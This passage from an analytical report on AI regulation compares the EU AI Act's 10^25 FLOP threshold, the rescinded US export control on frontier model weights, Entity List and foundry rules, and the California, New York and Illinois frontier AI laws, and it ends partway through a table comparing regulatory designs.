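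OpenAI will soon have to decide whether it is assessing a search engine or a chatbot, because its first risk assessment is due when the duties begin. The Commission can ask to see the supporting documents, but the public may wait much longer, because providers publish their assessments only after an independent audit. The first group of providers, whose duties began in August 2023, published theirs in late 2024. On the same schedule, the public would learn what OpenAI decided in the spring of 2028, unless the Commission publishes its decision first.

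## US export controls: model weights, named destinations and listed companies

The three EU laws name the models, services and companies they regulate more strictly, whereas the American rule on model weights named the destinations it treated more leniently.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the "AI diffusion rule" on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence.

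### What the entry covered

The heading of 4E091 reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". "Parameters" here means the model's weights. Foreign customers could still use the model through an app or a programming interface, because the rule put no new restrictions on either.

BIS singled out the weights because someone who holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, such as a refusal to help with biological weapons. A thief can also copy the weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. A terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's full abilities permanently.

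BIS set the threshold at 10^26 partly because government experts expected models of that size to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. It also thought that controlling smaller models would achieve little, because companies already stored the weights of such models around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

The control also covered some models trained abroad. If a French laboratory had trained a closed model above the threshold in France, using chips subject to US export rules, the weights would have fallen under 4E091, and the laboratory would have needed a US licence to send them to a Brazilian company.

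BIS was stricter than the European Commission about models trained on data from other models. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the computation used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to count the computation used to train that model.

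Suppose a developer trains a small model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and an eighth of that training uses private data generated by a closed model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the AI Act, the small model's total is 3 × 10^24 plus the operations used to generate the data. Under 4E091, the total also includes the closed model's training, which brings it above 2.03 × 10^26, so the small model needs a licence too.

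This closed the distillation gap in the European count but created a sharp jump at 10 percent. If the small model had done only 9 percent of its training on the same data, its total would have been 3 × 10^24, nearly 70 times lower, though its abilities might have been about the same.

### Open models and weaker closed models

The rule did not control published weights, however much compute the model had used. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Warsaw could therefore have published them online without a licence.

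BIS accepted this because it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. For example, small research groups use them to study safety, and small companies have built leading translation tools on them. The arrangement still depended on developers having commercial reasons to keep their best models private, and the rule did nothing to ensure that they would.

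If one developer published a model's weights, other developers' closed models could also become exempt from the controls. BIS saw no point in controlling a closed model weaker than the best open one, because an adversary could download the open one instead. The effective threshold was therefore meant to rise as open models improved.

The binding text, however, measured a model's weakness by its training compute. It excluded a closed model trained with fewer operations than someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 was exempt, even if secret methods had made it the better of the two. BIS believed that closed developers had such methods, so this was a real flaw in the drafting.

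A developer could apply this test itself, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS to classify the model.

If a company further trained an open model and kept the resulting weights private, those weights stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. For example, if the best open model took 8 × 10^25 operations, a company could train it for another 2.2 × 10^25 and keep the weights private without coming under 4E091, although the total would be 1.02 × 10^26. The control would apply if the company added 4 × 10^25.

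This rule was carelessly drafted too. BIS's introduction gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, while the legally binding entry gives 2.5 × 10^25. The entry also defines the reference amount by citing "Note 2", but it contains two notes with that number, one defining training operations and the other describing the comparison with open models. Since the government never enforced the rule, nobody had to decide which note BIS meant.

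### One model and several recipients

Suppose an American developer has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and matching the best open model would take 5 × 10^25. Neither exclusion applies, so by default the developer needs a licence to send the weights to any foreign country.

Its first customer is a Japanese company that wants to run the model in its own data centre in Osaka. Japan is on the list of destinations, which also includes Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The United States is also listed, so that American companies can use the same exception for their facilities abroad. The developer can send the weights to Osaka without a licence if the data centre meets the BIS security standards.

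Those standards required the operator to follow the US government's rules for highly sensitive data, have an outside assessor certify this every year, vet its staff and keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, it could offer only a narrow set of functions.

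For a model with a trillion two-byte parameters, the six-month limit works out at about 127 kilobytes per second. The security standards were due to apply from 15 January 2026, a year after publication.

The second customer is an Indian bank that wants the model on its own servers in Mumbai. India is not on the list, so the developer must apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial. The bank could still use the model over the internet. An American cloud company could also hold the weights in a secure data centre in Mumbai and serve the bank from there, because the exception depends on the company's home country.

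| Who would hold the weights | Position under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Japanese company, secure data centre in Japan | No licence needed |
| Japanese company, secure data centre in India | No licence needed |
| Japanese company, data centre in Japan below the security standard | Licence needed, with a presumption of approval |
| Indian company, data centre in India or Japan | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
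| Chinese company, data centre anywhere | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The third row is less certain than the others because two passages in BIS's introduction conflict. One describes a presumption of approval for listed destinations, and the other describes a presumption of denial for every application. The binding text requires the presumption of denial only for recipients based outside the listed destinations, which fits the first passage better.

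The rule formally put India, China and most EU member states in the same position on model weights. Only ten of the 27 EU members were on the list, and Poland, a NATO ally, was not among them. BIS said it chose destinations whose governments had acted to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not explain how each country measured up to these criteria, so a government left off the list had little reasoning to dispute.

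Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. The rule waived the licence requirement for permanent employees of companies based in listed destinations, so an Indian engineer at the American developer could work with the weights even though the Indian bank could not receive them.

### Approved data-centre operators

The rule also created a list of approved data-centre operators, called validated end users, but approval mainly helped them get chips. The Japanese company didn't need approval to hold the weights as long as its facility was secure. An approved Indian operator still couldn't hold them without a licence, because the conditions of approval restricted controlled weights to listed destinations and to facilities run by companies based there.

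Approval greatly increased the number of chips an operator could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured chip exports by total processing performance, a measure on which Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800. Most countries outside the list, other than those under a US arms embargo, each had a national allocation of 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. An approved operator got its own allocation in each country where it was approved, rising from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that those chips would not have counted against the country's allocation.

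Companies based in listed destinations could apply for a broader approval that covered most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in listed destinations and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The middle group of countries therefore had much better access to chips than to weights. BIS could allow them enough chips for ordinary uses but too few to train a frontier model. It couldn't ration weights this way, because anyone with one copy can make more.

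BIS also created a second list, for countries whose governments gave the United States security assurances. Allocations for the listed countries could double. The list was empty when BIS published the rule.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

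The law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that US allies and American AI companies had objected strongly to the rule, arguing that it could weaken competitiveness and undermine innovation. In *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Cassidy Levy Kent interpreted the decision to rescind it as a move away from broad licensing towards controls aimed at particular risks.

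BIS had answered some of these objections in the rule itself. It argued that the control on weights affected only the most advanced closed models and left companies free to sell access to them. It also argued that the exceptions let American developers build the data centres they needed abroad to serve foreign customers. In its view, a worldwide licence requirement was necessary because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

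These answers are fairly convincing for weights. According to BIS, developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves, so the rule would have blocked few sales. The answers are less convincing for chips, because the allocations would have limited ordinary sales to many friendly countries. Both controls were in the same document, but most of the commercial objections to it had little to do with weights.

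The order to enforcement staff did not repeal the diffusion rule, so the developer in the example still needed a licence on paper for the next 18 months, although BIS had said it wouldn't enforce the requirement. The rule also restated some earlier guidance, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says companies were unsure whether those parts still applied.

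### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security ended this uncertainty with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the diffusion rule. The rescission removed 4E091 from the Commerce Control List, according to Morrison Foerster. It kept two provisions on chips: an exception for manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips.

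The rule does not appear to have replaced 4E091 with another control on weights. Its summary describes three sets of new restrictions, all concerning chips or access to computing power. The Indian bank could therefore receive the 2 × 10^26 model today without a licence under 4E091.

Although 4E091 has gone, other export rules may still apply to some transfers, such as sending unpublished weights to a listed Chinese company. Controls on named recipients, including the Entity List, can cover items that have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List. These controls depend on who receives the weights, not on how much compute the model used.

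The new restrictions also combine a general threshold with named destinations. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. BIS adds together data centres that work as one network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several small sites.

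The threshold does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which BIS does not regard as the same kind of security threat. Data centres that already supplied more than this amount have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

This reverses part of an old policy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. BIS says in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipment.

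The rule also names Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of them, unless the chips are for a company based in the United States and the exporter files reports. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

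Unlike the 2025 list, this one burdens the countries on it, so smugglers benefit from any country missing from it. A smuggler who can no longer use Malaysia can look for a country that BIS has not yet named. The list therefore works only if BIS updates it faster than smugglers can switch countries.

### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

Smugglers can change companies even more easily than countries. Suppose BIS puts a Chinese chip company on the Entity List, and the company then sets up a subsidiary under a new name. The subsidiary is a separate legal person and is not on the list. An exporter could generally sell to it without the licence needed to sell to the parent, unless the exporter knew the goods were really for the parent.

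BIS published the affiliates rule on 30 September 2025 to deal with this problem. Its 50 percent ownership test would cover the new subsidiary from its first day. It would also cover a joint venture in which one listed company owned 30 percent and another owned 20.

The rule covers any company that is at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, and the company cannot avoid coverage by showing that its directors never take instructions from them. If listed parties own only 49 percent, BIS would have to add the company to the list by name to cover it, even if a listed shareholder controls it in practice.

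A company that is exactly 50 percent owned by a listed party can escape the rule if that party sells a few shares. Sometimes the government wants such a sale because it reduces the listed party's influence. In other cases a friendly buyer may hold the shares on the listed party's behalf, and an exporter in another country has little chance of finding out.

A company on the list can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to remove it or change its entry. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) estimates that the paperwork for such a request takes 15 hours. The estimate excludes any other work needed to persuade the US government that the company is no threat to national security.

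The affiliates rule was in force for less than six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the two-month length, and BIS did not consider public comments on the rule before issuing the extension.

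Exporters have to plan for the suspension either ending or continuing. A company can currently sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company without a licence, but if it agrees in December to deliver equipment in February, it may need one by the time it ships. Checking the customer's owners now would be sensible, even though the rule that makes ownership matter is suspended.

Data centres and chip exporters have to do some of this work anyway. The November 2026 rule requires them to check whether anyone in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This check overlaps with the affiliates rule but is not a substitute for it, because it applies to advanced computing and depends on where the owners are rather than whether they are on a list.

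### The foundry presumption

Companies that make chips for others face a harder problem, because the chip may not exist when the order arrives. Foundries manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and other firms then package and test them. The design might be for a powerful AI chip, and the customer might be a front for a company that could not legally buy one.

US law most tightly controls AI chips that have a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 combined with a high performance density. But a foundry may have to rely on the customer for these figures, and a customer trying to evade the controls has an incentive to understate them.

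In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which applies to foundries and packaging companies that want to export certain advanced logic chips. They must presume that the chips are in the controlled class and intended for data centres, and they then need a licence wherever the law requires one for such chips.

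The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption. The first uses an approved designer, which has applied to BIS and passed a review by a government committee. The second uses an approved packaging company. The third uses an authorised designer, which meets criteria in the regulation and can hold that status temporarily while it seeks approval.

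Suppose a start-up in Singapore orders an advanced camera chip from a foundry in Taiwan and states the chip's processing performance as 900. If the start-up has no approval or authorisation and no approved packaging company is involved, the foundry must presume the chip is a data-centre AI chip. If an approved designer orders an identical chip, the foundry can overcome the presumption and treat the chip according to its actual performance.

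Here, being listed by name serves as the rebuttal. A provider that contests the AI Act's presumption must present new evidence for each model, whereas a chip designer can be reviewed once and use its approval for many products. This avoids much repeated argument, but the foundry then relies more on the designer's reputation than on the chip. If BIS approves a dishonest designer, the presumption no longer protects against that designer's false figures.

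It also favours established companies. A large designer can apply once and spread the cost over millions of chips, while a new company may need its first chip made before it has any record to show a review committee. The paperwork is modest. In April 2026, BIS estimated that 20 more approved designers would spend a total of 385 hours on it, or about 19 hours each. Waiting for an answer is probably a greater burden for a start-up.

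In April, BIS moved the application date from 13 April to 31 December 2026, partly to give itself more time to process applications. After that date, an applicant can have authorised status for 180 days, so a designer whose 180 days began on 31 December would have it until 29 June 2027. If BIS had not decided on the application by then, the designer would lose this way around the presumption even if it had done nothing wrong.

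The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the presumption harder to overcome in its November 2026 rule, which reduced the number of routes open to designers in places where exporters need a licence for advanced AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the routes now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Since the same rule added Singapore to those places, the camera start-up appears to have lost some of its options on the day the rule took effect, although neither its design nor what BIS knew about the company had changed.

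## Revising thresholds and lists

BIS issued its November 2026 rule in a form that let it bring the new controls into force before considering comments. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each block the change before it takes effect.

Lists are easier to revise than thresholds because the authority that names a company can usually remove it by another decision. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission must check at least every three years whether each gatekeeper still meets the conditions. In the United States, a committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

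### Changing the AI Act's threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can update the Annex XIII criteria for individual designations by delegated act. Only new legislation can change the duties of the stricter tier or the provider's right to a rebuttal.

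This is a weak obligation because it has no deadline and the Commission judges what is necessary. A government that considers the number out of date would therefore find it hard to prove a breach.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states. After adopting it, the Commission must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. They then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. The act can enter into force sooner if both confirm they won't object.

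If the Commission published a draft on 7 December 2026 raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it could adopt the act by the end of January at best, since it normally allows four weeks for public comments. The objection period would run until the end of April, and the new threshold could apply from early May, about five months after the draft. Extending the objection period would delay that to August. If Parliament and the Council both said early that they would not object, the process might take two or three months, but that is unlikely for a threshold that governments and companies have argued about since early 2025.

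The Commission's power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, as activeMind.legal's *Article 97* sets out. The Commission can change the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP without this power, by rewriting its guidelines.

### Keeping 45 million at a tenth of the population

The Digital Services Act leaves the Commission much less to decide. Under Article 33, it must adjust the 45 million threshold by delegated act if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, or from its level at the last adjustment. The new number must equal 10 percent of the population, rounded to the nearest million.

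The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so its population would have to change by about 22 million for the threshold to be adjusted. The population has since grown only to about 450 million, and the threshold has not changed. At 470 million people, the threshold would become 47 million users. Births and migration are unlikely to cause that much growth soon, but the accession of a country as large as Ukraine could.

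This formula works well because official statisticians publish the population every year and nobody can manipulate the figure to escape regulation. However, the list of regulated services has grown by about half under the same threshold.

The Digital Markets Act is the most rigid of the three laws. The Commission can use delegated acts to adjust how companies count their users, but changing the thresholds themselves takes new legislation.

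### The dispute over 10^25

In January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the AI Act's threshold, and the criteria and indicators for systemic risk, before the duties began that August. Bertuzzi and Comte reported the request in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (2025), and noted that the economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral AI. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both from the presumption. This helps to explain the urgency of the request, though it doesn't make the French argument wrong.

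*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025), an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for exactly that number. It argued that the 10^25 threshold covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It also asked that companies be allowed to use capability tests instead of compute, although it conceded that benchmarks go out of date quickly and are not standardised. *AI Act Simplification* (2025), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, called for a regular schedule for revising the assessment methods and, in the long run, a capability-based approach.

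By July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, but wanted it combined with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) of the Act already provided one, so they presumably wanted a fuller version. Combining the two makes sense because a working rebuttal mechanism reduces the harm done by a threshold that is too low, which gives regulators less reason to raise the threshold very far.

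The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of EU digital law. The following month, the German government asked for criteria that go beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Unlike a higher threshold, broader criteria could also bring in models that the 10^25 threshold misses.

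In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) attributes this to an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

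EU legislators could also have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, made many other changes, including a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. But the Commission's edition of the Act, updated later that month, still gives 10^25 in Article 51. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a draft delegated act to change the threshold.

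### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. It puts two of them above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. It thinks another 22 models are probably below 10^25 but couldn't rule out that they reached it.

The list stops at mid-2025, so its count is now a minimum. Developers announced about two models of this size a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that rate, the total would have reached about 70 by December 2026.

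Many of the estimates are rough because developers often don't publish their compute. In those cases, Epoch AI infers it from test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the threshold. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models near the threshold are above it.

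Two forecasts extend further into the future. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below it much as it has been since 2010. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total computing power available for AI. They assume that this total grows about fourfold a year, that developers use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models they release, and that developers divide this share between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

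| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Epoch AI, count |
| Start of 2027 | No figure | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI, projection |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning, forecast |
| Start of 2030 | No figure | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI, projection |

Both forecasts predict rapid growth, but their agreement is weaker evidence because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database misses many lesser-known models, which matters more as a threshold falls further behind the leading models. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning note that some of the models they count may never reach the EU market.

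Counting models also exaggerates the number of companies involved. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the code of practice had in mind. A company that already has a safety team and a risk assessment for one model can reuse much of that work for the next. The forecasts are more worrying for the regulator, which has to look at each model, than for a large developer with six.

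### How a fixed number goes out of date

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 10^25 threshold was just under half the training compute of the leading model. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold. There have probably been larger runs whose size nobody has published.

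As a result, the presumption covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP today is roughly repeating what OpenAI did in 2023, with better methods and cheaper chips.

Those better methods also cause the opposite error. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that improved algorithms, data and model designs let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If such improvements halved the compute needed each year, a capability that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP at first would take 5 × 10^24 three years later, and a new model with that capability would be under the threshold.

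Developers can also improve results by using more compute when the model is run. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and an operator can let it work for longer or make several attempts. None of this adds to the training total. Epoch AI stopped trying to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores because this extra work had distorted the usual relationship between scores and training compute. It thinks the smaller versions, including o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below 10^25.

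This is becoming easier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

### Raising it to 10^26

Raising the compute threshold would be the simplest change, and it would fit the Act's purpose. The legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and a model trained with a fiftieth of the leader's compute usually won't. Heim and Koessler (2024) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds* that, on one reading of the Act, the Commission would have to keep adjusting the threshold as the frontier advances.

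It would also let the Commission concentrate on fewer models. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

But the benefit wouldn't last. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months, and the new threshold would then be as far behind the frontier as the old one is now. The delegated act would take about five of those months, during which frontier compute would nearly double. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^26 would cover 81 models at the end of 2028. That is half as many as 10^25 would cover, but still far more than either threshold covered in mid-2025.

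Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would also shift the burden of proof for every model between the old and new thresholds. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and 23 of those are below 10^26. After the change, the Commission would have to find such a model itself and show that it belongs in the tier. This matters for a new model that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP very efficiently, but hardly at all for a 2023 model that has already been widely studied.

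A smaller increase, for example to 3 × 10^25, would reduce this risk, but the compute used to train frontier models would grow by the same factor in about eight months.

### Tying it to the frontier

The threshold could instead be a fraction of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning test a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35. The Commission could use a forecast like this to plan its staffing.

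If Grok 4 is taken as the largest training run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, four are above that threshold and two are exactly at it.

The number of models that qualify each year is steady, but the total in the tier depends on whether older models stay in it. If they stay, four years at this rate add up to about 60 models. If a model drops out when newer models overtake it, the total stays small, but its provider can stop managing its risks even though it is just as dangerous as before. Epoch AI takes the first approach in its database, where a model keeps the "frontier" label if it was among the ten largest at release.

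A relative threshold would also make a company's duties depend on its competitors. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP while the largest run is 5 × 10^26, which puts the model in the tier. If a rival then announces a run of 10^27, the threshold rises to 10^26, and the developer's next model of the same size falls outside the tier. The threshold would rise even if the rival had wasted half its compute on a failed experiment. If the rival kept its total secret, the developer could not know where the threshold was. The Digital Services Act avoids these problems because its threshold is tied to population figures.

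The American model-weight rule had a similar difficulty, since its effective threshold rose with the best open model.

The Commission could avoid most of the uncertainty by calculating the threshold itself. It could collect the totals in confidence, publish a fixed number once a year and apply it only to models whose training starts afterwards. Bitkom has similarly proposed a regular schedule. But each new number would need its own delegated act unless the Commission could write the formula into one, and it is unclear whether a power to "amend the thresholds" allows this. A relative threshold would also not address efficient models, because it still measures only training compute.

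### Leaving it and correcting individual cases

The Commission has in effect chosen not to change the threshold for now, which leaves rebuttals and individual designations to correct its errors. Unlike rebuttals or a revised threshold, designation can account for efficient training and for compute used when a model is run, because Annex XIII lets the Commission consider the model's capabilities.

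A low threshold also has some value because it makes providers tell the Commission about models it might otherwise miss. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* considers compute most useful as a first filter that picks out models for closer evaluation. Under the AI Act, however, a provider with a model above the threshold takes on the full set of stricter duties at once.

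The greater difficulty is the volume of work. If the median forecast of 165 models at the end of 2028 is right and the providers of one in five contest the presumption, the Commission will have 33 cases, each requiring a comparison with the current frontier and a reasoned decision. The unit of 36 people also has other work, including the evaluations that would support designating models below the threshold. The Act allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally", which is a poor fit once most models above the threshold are far behind the most advanced ones.

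The Commission could reduce this work by publishing a benchmark score below which it would normally accept a rebuttal. A provider with an old or modest model could then run a few tests and submit the results, much as Apple could point to Apple Maps' small number of users. However, someone would have to keep the score up to date. Article 51(3) provides for adding benchmarks by delegated act, so a binding score would have to go through the same procedure, which the Commission has not yet used to change the threshold.

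## What the combination adds to a threshold or a list alone

Rebuttals, designations and updated benchmarks all take officials' time, and a simpler law might work nearly as well. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a simpler law that sets a threshold for frontier AI models but gives no official express power to exempt a model above it or add one below it.

### Three state laws without designations

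California's law came first, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and belongs to the stricter tier.

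Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A company can dispute its compute, its revenue or whether its model is general-purpose, but it can't argue that a model above the threshold is harmless.

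The original version of New York's RAISE Act also covered smaller models distilled from frontier ones if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At $2 per chip-hour, as in the earlier cost estimate, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold. The clause would therefore have covered many models that a compute threshold misses.

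The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no such clause, and its definitions match California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment also replaced a compute-spending test with the $500 million revenue test. Revenue is easier to check from a company's accounts, but it is a poor guide to what a laboratory can build. A well-funded start-up could spend $330 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and stay out of the stricter tier because it has no product to sell yet.

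Entity-based regulation selects companies instead of models. The case for it is good because one security team and one set of managers usually oversee all of a company's models, and the company outlasts each model. The state laws adopt only part of this idea, since they require a large developer's risk plan to cover its frontier models but not a dangerous small model from the same company.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large developers. The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

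The three states treat a dangerous model below the threshold much the same way. The Illinois column follows the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports on models below the threshold | Encouraged | No provision | Encouraged |
| Who recommends changes to the law | Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from 2028 | The emergency management agency, yearly from 2029 |
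| Who can change the threshold | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. New York's new office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, but the Act gives it no express power to change the definitions or name a model.

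New York and Illinois will publish lists of only those large developers that have filed the required statement. A company missing from a list may have broken the law by not filing, which in New York can cost it $1,000 a day.

### Twenty dangerous models in a hundred

Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold catches 30 models, 16 of them dangerous. The threshold misses four dangerous models and burdens 14 harmless ones.

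With rebuttals and individual designations added, the providers of all 14 harmless models contest the presumption and ten succeed. The regulator also finds and designates three of the four dangerous models that the threshold missed. The law now covers 23 models, 19 of them dangerous.

For the list alone, suppose the regulator can make 12 decisions a year and never names a harmless model.

| Design | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened | Individual decisions |
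|---|---|---|---|---|
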